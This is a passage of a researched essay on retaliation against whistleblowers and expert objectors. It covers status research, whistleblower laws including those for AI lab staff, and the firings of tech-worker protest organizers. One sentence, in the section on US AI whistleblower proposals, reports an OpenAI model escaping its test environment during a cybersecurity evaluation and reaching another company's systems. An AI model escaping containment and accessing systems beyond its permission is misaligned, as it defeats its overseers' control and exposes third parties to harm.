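Selection could even have reversed the true pattern, because everyone in the sample had filed a complaint. Suppose 100 highly valued employees and 100 others object privately to discrimination. Twenty of the valued employees and 40 of the others have bosses who would retaliate against a formal complaint. The remaining bosses settle 70 of the valued employees' cases and 20 of the others' before anyone files. Everyone else files a complaint. Of the 30 valued complainants, 20 (67 percent) suffer retaliation, compared with 40 of the 80 others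 (50 percent). The valued employees were half as likely to have a boss who would retaliate, but a survey of complainants would find a higher rate of retaliation against them.

Parmerlee and colleagues also found more retaliation against complainants whose cases lacked public support. This fits Near and Miceli's point that leaders fear the public will side with a credible whistleblower. The study therefore counts against one part of the protection argument and supports another, although some supporters may have backed away only after the employer retaliated against the complainant.

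### Status and credit

Groups seem to tolerate more dissent from members they already respect. *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) explains this with "idiosyncrasy credit", the good impressions a person has built up that let them depart from a group's expectations before the group punishes them. People earn credit mainly by being good at what the group does, but also through qualities such as outside status or being good company. They lose it by deviating, and they lose more when the deviations are serious or frequent. A person with high status loses less credit than a marginal member for the same act. If someone runs out of credit, the group no longer sees them as a member.

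On this theory, expertise gives someone credit that repeated objections can use up, even if every objection is correct. Suppose a star engineer has 12 credits and loses 2 with each objection, while a new tester has 6 and loses 3 each time. If neither earns more, the engineer can object five times and still have credit left, but the tester runs out after two objections.

That could be a serious problem for people whose job is to find faults. They object often, and a team that cares mainly about shipping products may give them little credit for being good at their job. But Hollander also noted that groups expect different things from different members. If a team expects its safety tester to object, her objections may not count as deviations. His paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether credit prevents retaliation at work.

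Later experiments support the idea that expectations matter. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) studied reactions to people who object on moral grounds in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* In one experiment, working adults recalled a time when they had failed to act on a colleague's questionable behavior, and described another colleague who had or hadn't objected. In the others, someone refused to take part in a hiring task with racist and sexist undertones or a team project that raised concerns about child labor.

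Objectors with more formal power seemed warmer than those with less, and faced fewer sanctions such as insults, pressure and unfriendliness. Wellman and colleagues think this is because people expect those in authority to take a stand and everyone else to comply. This power comes from a person's place in the hierarchy, so a brilliant researcher with no title may not benefit. The sanctions were also much milder than dismissal.

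In *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, Kundro and Rothbard found across four studies, one using archival data on 33,715 people, that power protects male objectors more than female ones. They attributed the difference to observers seeing the women as having less self-control.

Status also affects whether a boss notices that someone has spoken up. Howell, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Who Gets Credit for Input?*, studied 693 employees in 89 credit union units. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more credit to those who belonged to the ethnic majority, worked full-time or were central in the unit's informal networks. Some lower-status groups spoke up more, but not enough to close the gap in credit. Credit for speaking up predicted performance evaluations a year later.

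This is evidence that status brings rewards for speaking up, but not that it prevents punishment. Informal networks are also fragile protection, because an employee who is excluded from meetings and projects can become less central to them. If Ruth's colleagues stop including her after she raises one warning, her manager may give her less credit for the next.

High status can also backfire. Rosen's *Encouraging Voice Over Time* describes a 2022 study suggesting that high-status people can become careless about their tone, which can lead managers to react worse.

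### High performers as targets

High performers can attract hostility even from people who have never heard them object to anything. In a study of 4,874 university staff in 339 work groups, Kim and Glomb (2014), in *Victimization of high performers*, found that high performers were more likely to be mistreated. In a second study of 217 employees at three organizations, colleagues' envy helped explain the pattern, which was weaker when identification with the work group was stronger.

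In *Is it Better to Be Average?*, Jensen, Patel and Raver (2014) collected data three times from 576 people in 62 groups and found that high performers tended to face covert mistreatment from their peers, while low performers tended to face open aggression. They argue that people consider the risk of attacking a particular target, and that openly attacking someone valuable is riskier. But high performers who seemed self-serving faced more open aggression than low performers did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Both Stars and Blunderers Get Bullied at Work*.

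Colleagues may also have mixed motives toward high performers, who can win rewards for the whole group but also compete with other members for scarce resources. Maryland Smith Research (2017) describes a two-part study, including a field experiment with salon workers in Taiwan, in which peers both supported and undermined the same high performers. Managers may envy them too. *Supervisory Abuse of High Performers* argues that supervisors who often compare themselves with others are more likely to abuse subordinates who outperform them.

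None of these studies is about people who spoke up, so they don't show that experts suffer more retaliation. They suggest that some mistreatment of expert whistleblowers would have happened even if they had stayed silent. The findings on covert mistreatment suggest that being valued may change the form of retaliation more than it reduces the amount. For example, an employer who needs Ruth too much to fire her can still stop inviting her to meetings.

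### An engineer and a researcher

How much protection an expert gets depends on what her work does for the employer. Suppose Ruth's company is about to launch a new drill. Ines, an engineer, designs its charger, and Paul, a researcher, studies how its batteries fail. Their skills are equally scarce, and replacing either of them would cost $1 million.

Each of them says the launch should wait six months, which would cost the company $20 million. If management leaves the objector alone, the chance of a postponement is 30 percent. Dismissing either of them would reduce that chance to 10 percent and so save $4 million on average.

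Without Ines, the company would have to launch with a worse charger and lose $10 million in sales. It would save $2 million without Paul, because it could skip tests that would delay the launch by a few weeks.

| Effect of dismissal on the company | Ines, the engineer | Paul, the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a replacement | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Doing without their work | −$10 million | +$2 million |
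| Lower chance of a postponement | +$4 million | +$4 million |
| Total | −$7 million | +$5 million |

The company would lose by dismissing Ines and gain by dismissing Paul, though they are equally hard to replace and made the same objection.

This calculation leaves out the purpose of Paul's work. Suppose his tests reduce the chance of a battery fire by five percentage points, and a fire would cost the company $200 million. His work is then worth another $10 million on average, and dismissing him would cost the company $5 million. But a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may ignore this and dismiss him anyway, especially since nobody can point to a fire that Paul prevented.

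Ines isn't entirely safe either. She is well protected from dismissal, but management could keep her on the charger and exclude her from decisions about the launch. Suppose this reduces the chance of a postponement from 30 to 15 percent, which saves $3 million on average, but slows her work at a cost of $500,000. If she resigned over it, the company would lose $11 million. Excluding her therefore makes financial sense unless management thinks the chance that she would resign is above about 23 percent.

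### Scarcity and dependence

An employee is scarce if few people can do her kind of work and many employers want it done. An employer depends on her if it would lose a lot without her in particular. These often go together, but not always. An expert on a product that her company has just cancelled may get offers from every competitor while her own employer no longer needs her. A payroll clerk with common skills may be harder to fire than the expert because only she understands a twenty-year-old computer system, though she would recover more slowly if she were fired.

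Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing and retaliation separately, and predicted that people with good job prospects would blow the whistle more often. A shortage of battery scientists could therefore lead more of them to object without making employers more tolerant of objections.

A threat to leave deters retaliation only if the employer wants the employee to stay. If the company wants Paul to leave, his good job prospects may make retaliation easier, because he may take another offer as soon as his work becomes unpleasant. The company then doesn't have to fire him and may avoid a lawsuit.

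### The market for AI researchers

Some AI researchers can get very lucrative job offers elsewhere. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a small number of people in leadership roles were getting such offers.

Offers of this size are evidence of what companies will pay people to make models more capable, but they don't show that a lab would pay as much for someone whose tests might delay a release. Safety researchers could leave for rival labs, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or independent evaluators such as METR, which test models for dangerous abilities. But government bodies and nonprofits usually pay much less than the labs, and someone who leaves loses her say in the decision she objected to.

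Scarce expertise does not guarantee job security either. Both leads of Google's AI ethics team and three OpenAI safety researchers lost their jobs, though the companies dispute that this was punishment for speaking up.

Unvested equity, meaning shares that she receives only if she stays, is one reason an AI researcher may find it hard to leave. Suppose a lab grants her $4 million in shares, a quarter of which vest each year. If she left after one year, she would give up $3 million, or $9 million if the share price had tripled. A new employer might match that, but a nonprofit evaluator almost certainly couldn't. She would normally also lose the unvested shares if the lab dismissed her, so high pay can make her more dependent on her employer. Near and Miceli (1985) similarly suggested that employees who are paid more than they could get elsewhere may feel they have few alternatives.

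Immigration rules can tie an employee to her employer even more strongly. An employee on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Even a researcher whom several labs want to hire may struggle to complete interviews and paperwork in that time.

Confidentiality makes it harder for an expert to use her credibility outside the lab. Inside the lab, a safety researcher can show colleagues the test results that worry her. If she leaves, she may be able to say only that she is worried, and people who can't see the evidence may find the company's reassurances just as convincing. She may also be unable to show other employers her best work. California law voids most noncompete agreements, but she still has to keep her former employer's secrets.

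Automation could weaken experts' position further. If AI agents could do enough of Ines's work to reduce the lost sales from $10 million to $2 million, dismissing her would gain the company $1 million instead of losing it $7 million. But automation might also make some researchers more valuable, particularly those who choose which experiments to run or can tell when an agent's results are wrong. It is still hard to tell which effect is larger, because the number of researchers a lab could do without is harder to measure than the number of research tasks an agent can complete.

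## Do laws and reporting channels reduce retaliation?

Whistleblower laws probably encourage some people to report wrongdoing, but there is little evidence that they make retaliation less common. Companies with busy internal hotlines face fewer lawsuits, but lawsuit counts don't measure how companies treat the people who call. Most whistleblower laws also protect only people who report a violation of the law, and many of the dangers a safety researcher at an AI lab might warn about are legal.

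### Before and after the federal laws

Congress banned retaliation against federal whistleblowers in 1978 and strengthened the ban in 1989. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) surveyed federal employees in 1980, 1983 and 1992, which let Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan (1999) treat the change in the law as a natural experiment. The figures in the MSPB's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) show that reported retaliation rose after the 1989 change, although Congress had hoped it would fall.

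| | 1983 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who observed wrongdoing | 23% | 18% |
| Observers who reported it | 30% | 50% |
| Reporters whose identity became known | 61% | 56% |
| Known reporters who perceived reprisal or a threat of it | 24% | 37% |

Multiplying the four rows gives the share of employees who reported wrongdoing, became known as the source and then perceived a reprisal or threat. That share was about 10 in 1,000 in 1983 and about 19 in 1,000 in 1992.

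Among people who perceived reprisal, demotions, suspensions and unwanted transfers also became less common, while poor appraisals rose from 21 to 47 percent. The Merit Systems Protection Board suspected that managers had switched to actions they thought they could get away with. Of the employees who took some action against a reprisal or threat, 45 percent said doing so got them into more trouble, 44 percent said it made no difference, and 9 percent said the agency withdrew the reprisal. The board concluded that amending the law again might not be the best approach.

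This evidence doesn't show that the 1989 law caused more retaliation. The law applied to nearly the whole federal workforce at once, so there was no comparison group, and budget cuts may have made colleagues more hostile to anyone who reported waste.

The law may not have caused the rise in reporting either. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, a review from about the same time, compared federal employees before and after an earlier legal change, and states with and without whistleblower laws. It concluded that legal sanctions had been "singularly unsuccessful" in encouraging whistleblowing, and that organizations' own formal procedures had worked somewhat better.

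Newer research has better comparison groups. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found that after several US states limited the non-disclosure agreements employers can impose, whistleblowers prompted more safety inspections there than elsewhere, and reported violations rose. But employers can respond to a law in ways that a retaliation survey would miss. *Protected but Punished?* (Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, 2025) found that companies with a history of misconduct may lower wages when whistleblower protection gets stronger.

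### Why reporting and retaliation can rise together

A law can make every whistleblower safer and still raise the retaliation rate, because it changes who reports. Suppose 100 employees see wrongdoing. Forty have tolerant bosses, who retaliate against 10 percent of those who report, and 60 have vindictive bosses, who retaliate against 50 percent. Most people with vindictive bosses keep quiet, so only 5 of them report, compared with 25 of those with tolerant bosses. On average, 5 of the 30 who report suffer retaliation, or 17 percent.

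Now suppose a new law cuts both risks by a fifth, to 8 and 40 percent, and so persuades more people to speak up. Thirty employees with tolerant bosses and 20 with vindictive ones report. About 21 percent of them, or roughly 10 people, suffer retaliation. The rate has gone up and the number of victims has doubled, although each person's risk has gone down.

Publicity about a law may also teach employees to recognize retaliation. Someone who once blamed a bad appraisal on an unfair boss may now, perhaps correctly, call it retaliation.

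Defenders of any law could use these explanations to explain away a rising retaliation rate, since the rate could rise whether the law works or fails. A better test would compare retaliation rates between similar employees who are and aren't covered by the law.

### What happened to Sarbanes-Oxley complaints

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies from retaliation for reporting fraud. Supporters called it one of the strongest such laws in the world. An employee complains first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that mostly deals with workplace safety, and can then appeal to an administrative law judge.

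Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined every decision from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6 percent), and judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5 percent). Moberly's *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (2012) extended the count to 2011. OSHA has published outcomes for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| OSHA outcomes | 2002–2011 | 2018–2023 |
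|---|---|---|
| Decided for the employee | 23 | 9 |
| Decided for the employer | 1,237 | 466 |
| Employee's share of decisions | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Settled | 318 | 156 |

Counting settlements as successes raises employees' success rate to about 22 percent in the first period and 26 percent in the second. But a settlement may be generous or may be a token payment to end a weak case. Some employees with strong cases also leave OSHA's process for federal court, as the law allows when the agency takes too long. There were 89 such cases in the second period.

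Moberly concedes that win rates are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many complaints deserved to succeed. The reasons he gives for the losses are therefore more informative than the rates. In the early cases, OSHA rejected two-thirds of complaints without deciding whether the employee's report had led to the punishment. Some employees had missed the filing deadline, which was then only 90 days. Administrative law judges ruled that others worked for a private subsidiary or had reported fraud that didn't concern securities.

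When OSHA reached the question of cause, employees won 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before judges. The judges' figure comes from about ten cases at most, but Moberly thinks OSHA was applying the wrong burden of proof. Government auditors later reviewed OSHA's whistleblower investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws and found serious problems. In 23 percent of the cases they reviewed, the investigator hadn't formally interviewed the person who complained.

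In 2012 Moberly hoped that new officials and better training would help. The share of decisions in employees' favor has barely moved since.

### Internal hotlines

Sarbanes-Oxley also required public companies to set up internal channels for complaints about accounting. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made through such channels at more than 1,000 US companies. Over half were about personnel matters such as harassment, and only 0.7 percent were about accounting.

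Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an earlier version of the study, in which companies that used their hotline one standard deviation more had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. A high number of reports is therefore not a sign that a company is unusually badly run, and may mean that employees trust the hotline or that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them.

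This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both promote their hotline and get sued less, and companies with weaker corporate governance did use their hotlines less. The study also has no data on retaliation, and a company could fix every problem its employees report but still sideline the people who reported them.

Some hotlines don't work well. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes tested company hotlines by reporting four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. He ran into at least one obstacle in 20 percent of cases, according to *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023).

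Anonymity also protects employees less in a specialized team. If only four people at a lab have seen a worrying test result, an anonymous report about it has only four possible authors.

### Proving a retaliation claim

US retaliation laws differ in detail, but most cases go through five steps:

1. The employee shows that she did something the law protects, such as reporting fraud to a supervisor.
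2. She shows that the employer then took an adverse action against her, meaning one harmful enough for the law to count.
3. She offers evidence that the first led to the second. Often this is that the employer knew about her report and acted soon afterwards.
4. The employer gives a lawful reason for what it did, such as poor performance.
5. She tries to show that this reason is a pretext, for example because the employer changed its story or treated other people more leniently.

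A whistleblower's case can depend on how much she has to prove about why she was fired. Suppose Ruth's company fires her for sending a test schedule to her private email, and the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that it would have fired her even if she had never warned anyone about the fire. She would lose under laws that require her to show that she would have kept her job if she hadn't given the warning. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she would only have to show that the warning contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but 60 percent probably isn't enough, so she would probably win. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower also doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

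Claims of informal marginalization often fail at the second step. In a 2006 discrimination case, the Supreme Court asked whether the employer's action might have discouraged a reasonable worker from complaining. The Court thought leaving someone out of lunch would normally be too trivial, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch important to her career might not be. Ruth would therefore need to show what she lost by missing the planning meetings. Deadlines make this harder, because the time limit for complaining about the first incidents may pass before she can see a pattern.

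A dismissal for breaking a rule usually passes the second step easily, but at the fourth the employer can cite the broken rule. At the fifth, Ruth would need to identify colleagues who broke the same rule and kept their jobs, and a small company may have none. Many courts also ask only whether the employer honestly believed its stated reason, not whether firing her was sensible.

If the warning itself was the breach, the case depends on the first step and on whether any law protected that disclosure to that person.

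### Employees who protest together

A different law, the National Labor Relations Act, protects many group protests. It gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. The law can also protect an employee who complains alone if she is speaking for others or trying to get them to join her.

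The Act doesn't cover independent contractors, managers who shape company policy, or supervisors. A supervisor can be anyone who uses independent judgment to assign or direct other people's work. At an AI lab, that could exclude many team leads, so the Act may not protect the people whose signatures would give a letter the most weight.

The protest must also concern the employees' own interests as employees. Ruth and two colleagues would be protesting about working conditions if they objected that an endurance test could burn the technicians in the room, but they might not be if their objection was that the finished batteries could burn customers. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that it did not protect nurses who called a state hotline about excessive heat in their facility, because they were concerned for the patients.

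Workers can lose legal protection even when they have a real grievance about their jobs. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programs without mentioning the dispute. In 2017 an appeals court ruled against sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave and put up posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' food. The workers had connected the danger to their working conditions, but the court considered the attack on the product too disloyal.

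Employees who write a letter saying only that a model could harm the public are therefore taking a legal risk. They would have a better case if they also asked for something that affects their own work, such as more time for testing or an end to agreements that stop them from speaking. The Board's interpretation of the Act also tends to change as presidents appoint new members.

### The law for staff at AI labs

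California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with whistleblower protections written for frontier AI developers. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

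These employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Such reports don't have to meet the threshold, so a researcher doesn't have to show that anyone might have died when she reports that her lab skipped a test it had promised to run.

SB 53 also uses a standard of proof like Sarbanes-Oxley's and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it covers reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, not to journalists or outside researchers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. For instance, an engineer who works on making models more capable might notice a danger but not qualify for protection.

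New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers safety frameworks and incident reports but doesn't itself protect employees against retaliation. The state's general whistleblower law is more useful for safety staff because it protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. Employees normally have to try telling a supervisor before they go to a public body.

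In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a warning that a lab failed to do so can count as a report of a violation. The directive also protects employees more than most US law does on two of the problems above. It forbids ostracism as a form of retaliation, and once an employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had a good reason for its actions. Member countries apply the directive through their own employment laws, so it probably offers little to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

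The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both were still proposals in August 2026, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add other AI provisions to the defense bill. If Congress doesn't pass Grassley's bill by early January 2027, it will expire and he would have to reintroduce it.

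Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals mainly because they would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no law has been broken and the danger falls short of 50 casualties. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The proposals would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration, and the defense-bill version covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues still see significant gaps, because the proposals don't address every pressure that keeps AI staff quiet.

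One objection to broad protection is that it invites bad reports as well as good ones. In a laboratory experiment, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017) found that basing protection on the employee's belief, which made it easy to obtain, led to more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. The federal proposals require the belief to be reasonable, which should screen out some fraudulent reports. But reasonable experts disagree about how dangerous AI models are, so an employer could fairly complain that almost any serious worry might qualify.

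Enforcement could matter more than a law's wording. Grassley's bill would send complaints first to the Department of Labor, whose agency OSHA has ruled for few Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers. According to JD Supra, a budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut the OSHA staff who handle whistleblower complaints under the main workplace safety law by about a third, to 76. Whoever handled AI cases would have to judge whether a researcher's fears about a model were reasonable, which is probably harder than understanding an accounting fraud.

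## What happened to the organizers of technology-worker protests after 2018?

Technology companies have fired some protest organizers since 2018, while most employees who only signed a petition or joined a walkout seem to have escaped punishment. One exception was Google, which dismissed dozens of people in response to sit-ins in April 2024. Employers have nearly always said they were enforcing company rules, not punishing dissent. Judges have rarely decided who was right, because most of the cases were settled or failed for other reasons.

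Many of these disputes went to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), and headline writers often confuse the stages of its procedure. A worker who thinks an employer has broken labor law files a charge. If the agency's regional office finds merit in the charge, it can issue a complaint, which is an allegation by the government. A judge then hears both sides, and the loser can appeal to the Board and then to the courts. Until a judge or the Board rules, there is no finding that the employer broke the law. The parties can settle at any stage, often without the employer admitting anything.

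### Google's petition and walkout

Project Maven was a $9 million contract for Google to develop computer vision for US military drones. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022, *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*). Nine engineers also refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between government data and everyone else's, which Google needed to compete for secure government contracts.

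In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. Some employees resigned in protest, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. No dismissals over the petition or the engineers' refusal became widely known. Boag and colleagues write that Google didn't want to alienate or circumvent the nine engineers. This fits the earlier argument that experts are safest when their employer needs their particular work.

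In November 2018 more than 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment allegations against senior executives, some of whom had left with multimillion-dollar exit packages. Google announced changes to its harassment policies a week later, according to TechSpot.

Two of the seven organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said in an internal letter in April 2019 that Google had retaliated against them. Whittaker led Google's Open Research Group and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She wrote that after Google disbanded its AI ethics council, the company told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics and her work at the institute. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said Google told her two months after the walkout that it was demoting her. When she complained to human resources,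 she was told to take medical leave although she wasn't sick, according to CIO Dive. Packt Hub reported that she also said her manager began to ignore her and reassigned her work.

Google responded that it prohibits retaliation and investigates all allegations, according to Fortune (2019). Both women left the company within months, and no judge ever examined their claims. Stapleton described both a formal sanction (the demotion) and informal marginalization. In Whittaker's case, the timing leaves the cause unclear. If Google did restrict her work because of her activism, it may have been reacting to the employee protests over the ethics council rather than to the walkout.

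### The Google dismissals of November 2019

Google fired four software engineers on November 25, 2019. Rebecca Rivers had protested against Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection, and Laurence Berland had protested against YouTube's handling of hate speech. Bergen and Eidelson (2019) report that Google told its staff the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of data security policies by accessing documents outside the scope of their jobs. Rivers and Berland said they didn't trust that explanation.

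Google then fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, who had created a pop-up message telling colleagues about their right to organize. The message appeared when they visited Google's community guidelines or the website of the consultants Google had hired to advise it on unions.

Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor and former NLRB attorney, told Fortune (2019) that Google would probably have to reinstate the engineers with back pay if it had not fired other employees who did the same things.

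The test was inconclusive. In December 2020 the NLRB issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally spied on workers and fired two of them, Berland and Spiers (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). The case later expanded to include claims that Google had fired people for protesting against its relationship with the border agency. Berland settled privately on undisclosed terms. The NLRB approved that settlement in July 2021 (Fortune, 2021), and a trial on the other claims began soon afterwards.

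The remaining workers settled in 2022. The terms are confidential, and none of the four fired engineers in the settlement got their jobs back, according to Vice. Google denied wrongdoing, and the judge dismissed the case. Spiers called the result "about as much a victory as can be had through the NLRB". Google's lawyer had argued at the trial that US law does not protect employees who protest against a customer, and the settlement left that question open.

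ABC17 News' *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* describes documents from the case about "Project Vivian", an effort by Google to discourage unionization. Google said it had decided not to use materials or ideas from consultants. The documents make an anti-union motive more plausible, but they don't show why Google fired these particular people.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

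Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Their dispute with Google began over a research paper, not a mass protest. Gebru had co-written a paper on the costs and risks of large language models, and managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says it fired her. Axios' *Google's idyllic campus image shattered by protester firings* (2024) reports that Google still says she resigned, while Boag and colleagues describe both women as fired.

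Mitchell then used an automated script to search her company email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account and fired her in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. The alleged breach is hard to separate from her protest because she was gathering evidence for the protest at the time.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and a leading conference on the ethics of computing suspended Google's sponsorship. Google later said it would change how it handles sensitive departures, but neither woman returned. Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker argued in a Wired article, summarized in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), that AI workers should organize because their skills are hard to replace.

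### Amazon, Apple and SpaceX

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa helped lead Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. In 2019 employees publicly backed a shareholder resolution asking Amazon to report on its plans for climate change. Shareholders rejected it, 70 to 30 percent, but Amazon later launched its Climate Pledge, a promise to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement ten years early. In January 2020 hundreds of employees publicly criticized the company's climate record at the same time, deliberately breaking a rule against commenting on its business without approval.

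Amazon fired Cunningham and Costa in April 2020, after they had also criticized warehouse conditions during the pandemic. The company said they had repeatedly violated internal policies (Meyersohn, 2021, *Amazon settles case with former employees who claim they were illegally fired*). A year later, NLRB investigators found merit in their charge, though no judge had ruled on it (Day, 2021, *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*).

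Amazon settled in September 2021. According to the two women, quoted in GeekWire, Amazon had to pay their lost wages and post a notice telling its technology and warehouse workers that it can't fire them for organizing. This is the best legal result for fired organizers among these cases.

In 2021, Apple employees running a campaign called #AppleToo collected hundreds of accounts of harassment, discrimination and unequal pay. Apple fired one of the campaign's leaders, Janneke Parrish, that October. Parrish said the company's stated reason was that she had deleted apps and files from company devices during a leak investigation. She denied being behind the leak. A month earlier, Apple had fired Ashley Gjøvik, an engineering program manager who had complained publicly about harassment and possible toxic waste under her office. Apple said Gjøvik had disclosed confidential product information,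 but she said the firing was retaliation. The NLRB alleged in a 2024 complaint that Parrish's dismissal was illegal, but reportedly withdrew that claim the following year.

The SpaceX case began in 2022 with an open letter criticizing "inappropriate, disparaging, sexually charged comments on Twitter" by Elon Musk, the chief executive. About 400 employees reportedly signed it. SpaceX fired several of the people behind it, and its president told staff that the letter had made colleagues feel pressured and bullied. In January 2024 the NLRB alleged that SpaceX had illegally fired eight employees, including some who had written the letter (Eidelson and Grush, 2024).

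The NLRB dropped the case in early 2026 without deciding whether the firings were retaliation. Another agency, which oversees railroads and airlines, had concluded that SpaceX was under its authority, partly because space transport includes air travel. The law that agency enforces gives employees who protest together much less protection than the law the NLRB enforces. According to Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026), the fired engineers were still suing in California for retaliation and sexual harassment, and SpaceX was trying to force that case into private arbitration.

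### Protests over Israeli contracts

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On April 16, 2024, employees who wanted Google to end the deal occupied offices in New York and California for nearly ten hours. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, according to Fortune (2024). Google's head of security wrote that protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically impeded their colleagues.

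Google dismissed more people the following week. The organizers, No Tech for Apartheid, counted about 50 dismissals in total and said some of those dismissed were "non-participating bystanders", Quartz reported. Google said it had used coworkers' reports to identify people who had hidden their faces or badges. The workers filed a charge with the NLRB covering about 50 people whom Google had fired or put on leave, according to Claims Journal. Google kept the contract, and the NLRB does not appear to have ruled on the charge.

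Microsoft employees started a similar campaign in May 2024 with a petition asking the company to end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. That October, two of the organizers held a vigil and fundraiser on Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Security staff had told them repeatedly to move it to public property nearby, because Microsoft had not authorized it and they had advertised it to outsiders. Microsoft fired both, citing company policy and their refusal to follow those instructions.

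In July 2026 NLRB lawyers advised that the dismissals were lawful (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). They reasoned that the organizers held the event to oppose the contracts and help people in Gaza, not to improve working conditions. Although the petition included a demand about employees' safety, the lawyers noted that the invitation linked to it only indirectly. They also found no good evidence that Microsoft had a hidden motive, since the employee who brought the charge had not been punished for launching the campaign or distributing the petition.

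This was staff advice, not a ruling by the Board. The law firm McCarter points out that a board under another administration could decide differently. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* reports that the same office had taken the opposite view of Amazon's firing of Cunningham and Costa. The protests' different aims explain at least part of the contrast, because warehouse safety is a working condition and a cloud contract with Israel is not.

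Microsoft dismissed more protesters in 2025, including Joe Lopez, an engineer who interrupted the chief executive's keynote, and two employees who had joined a sit-in at the company president's office. Microsoft cited safety concerns and serious breaches of its policies. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company credited the newspaper's reporting, so it's hard to know how much the protests contributed.

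### Organizers and ordinary participants

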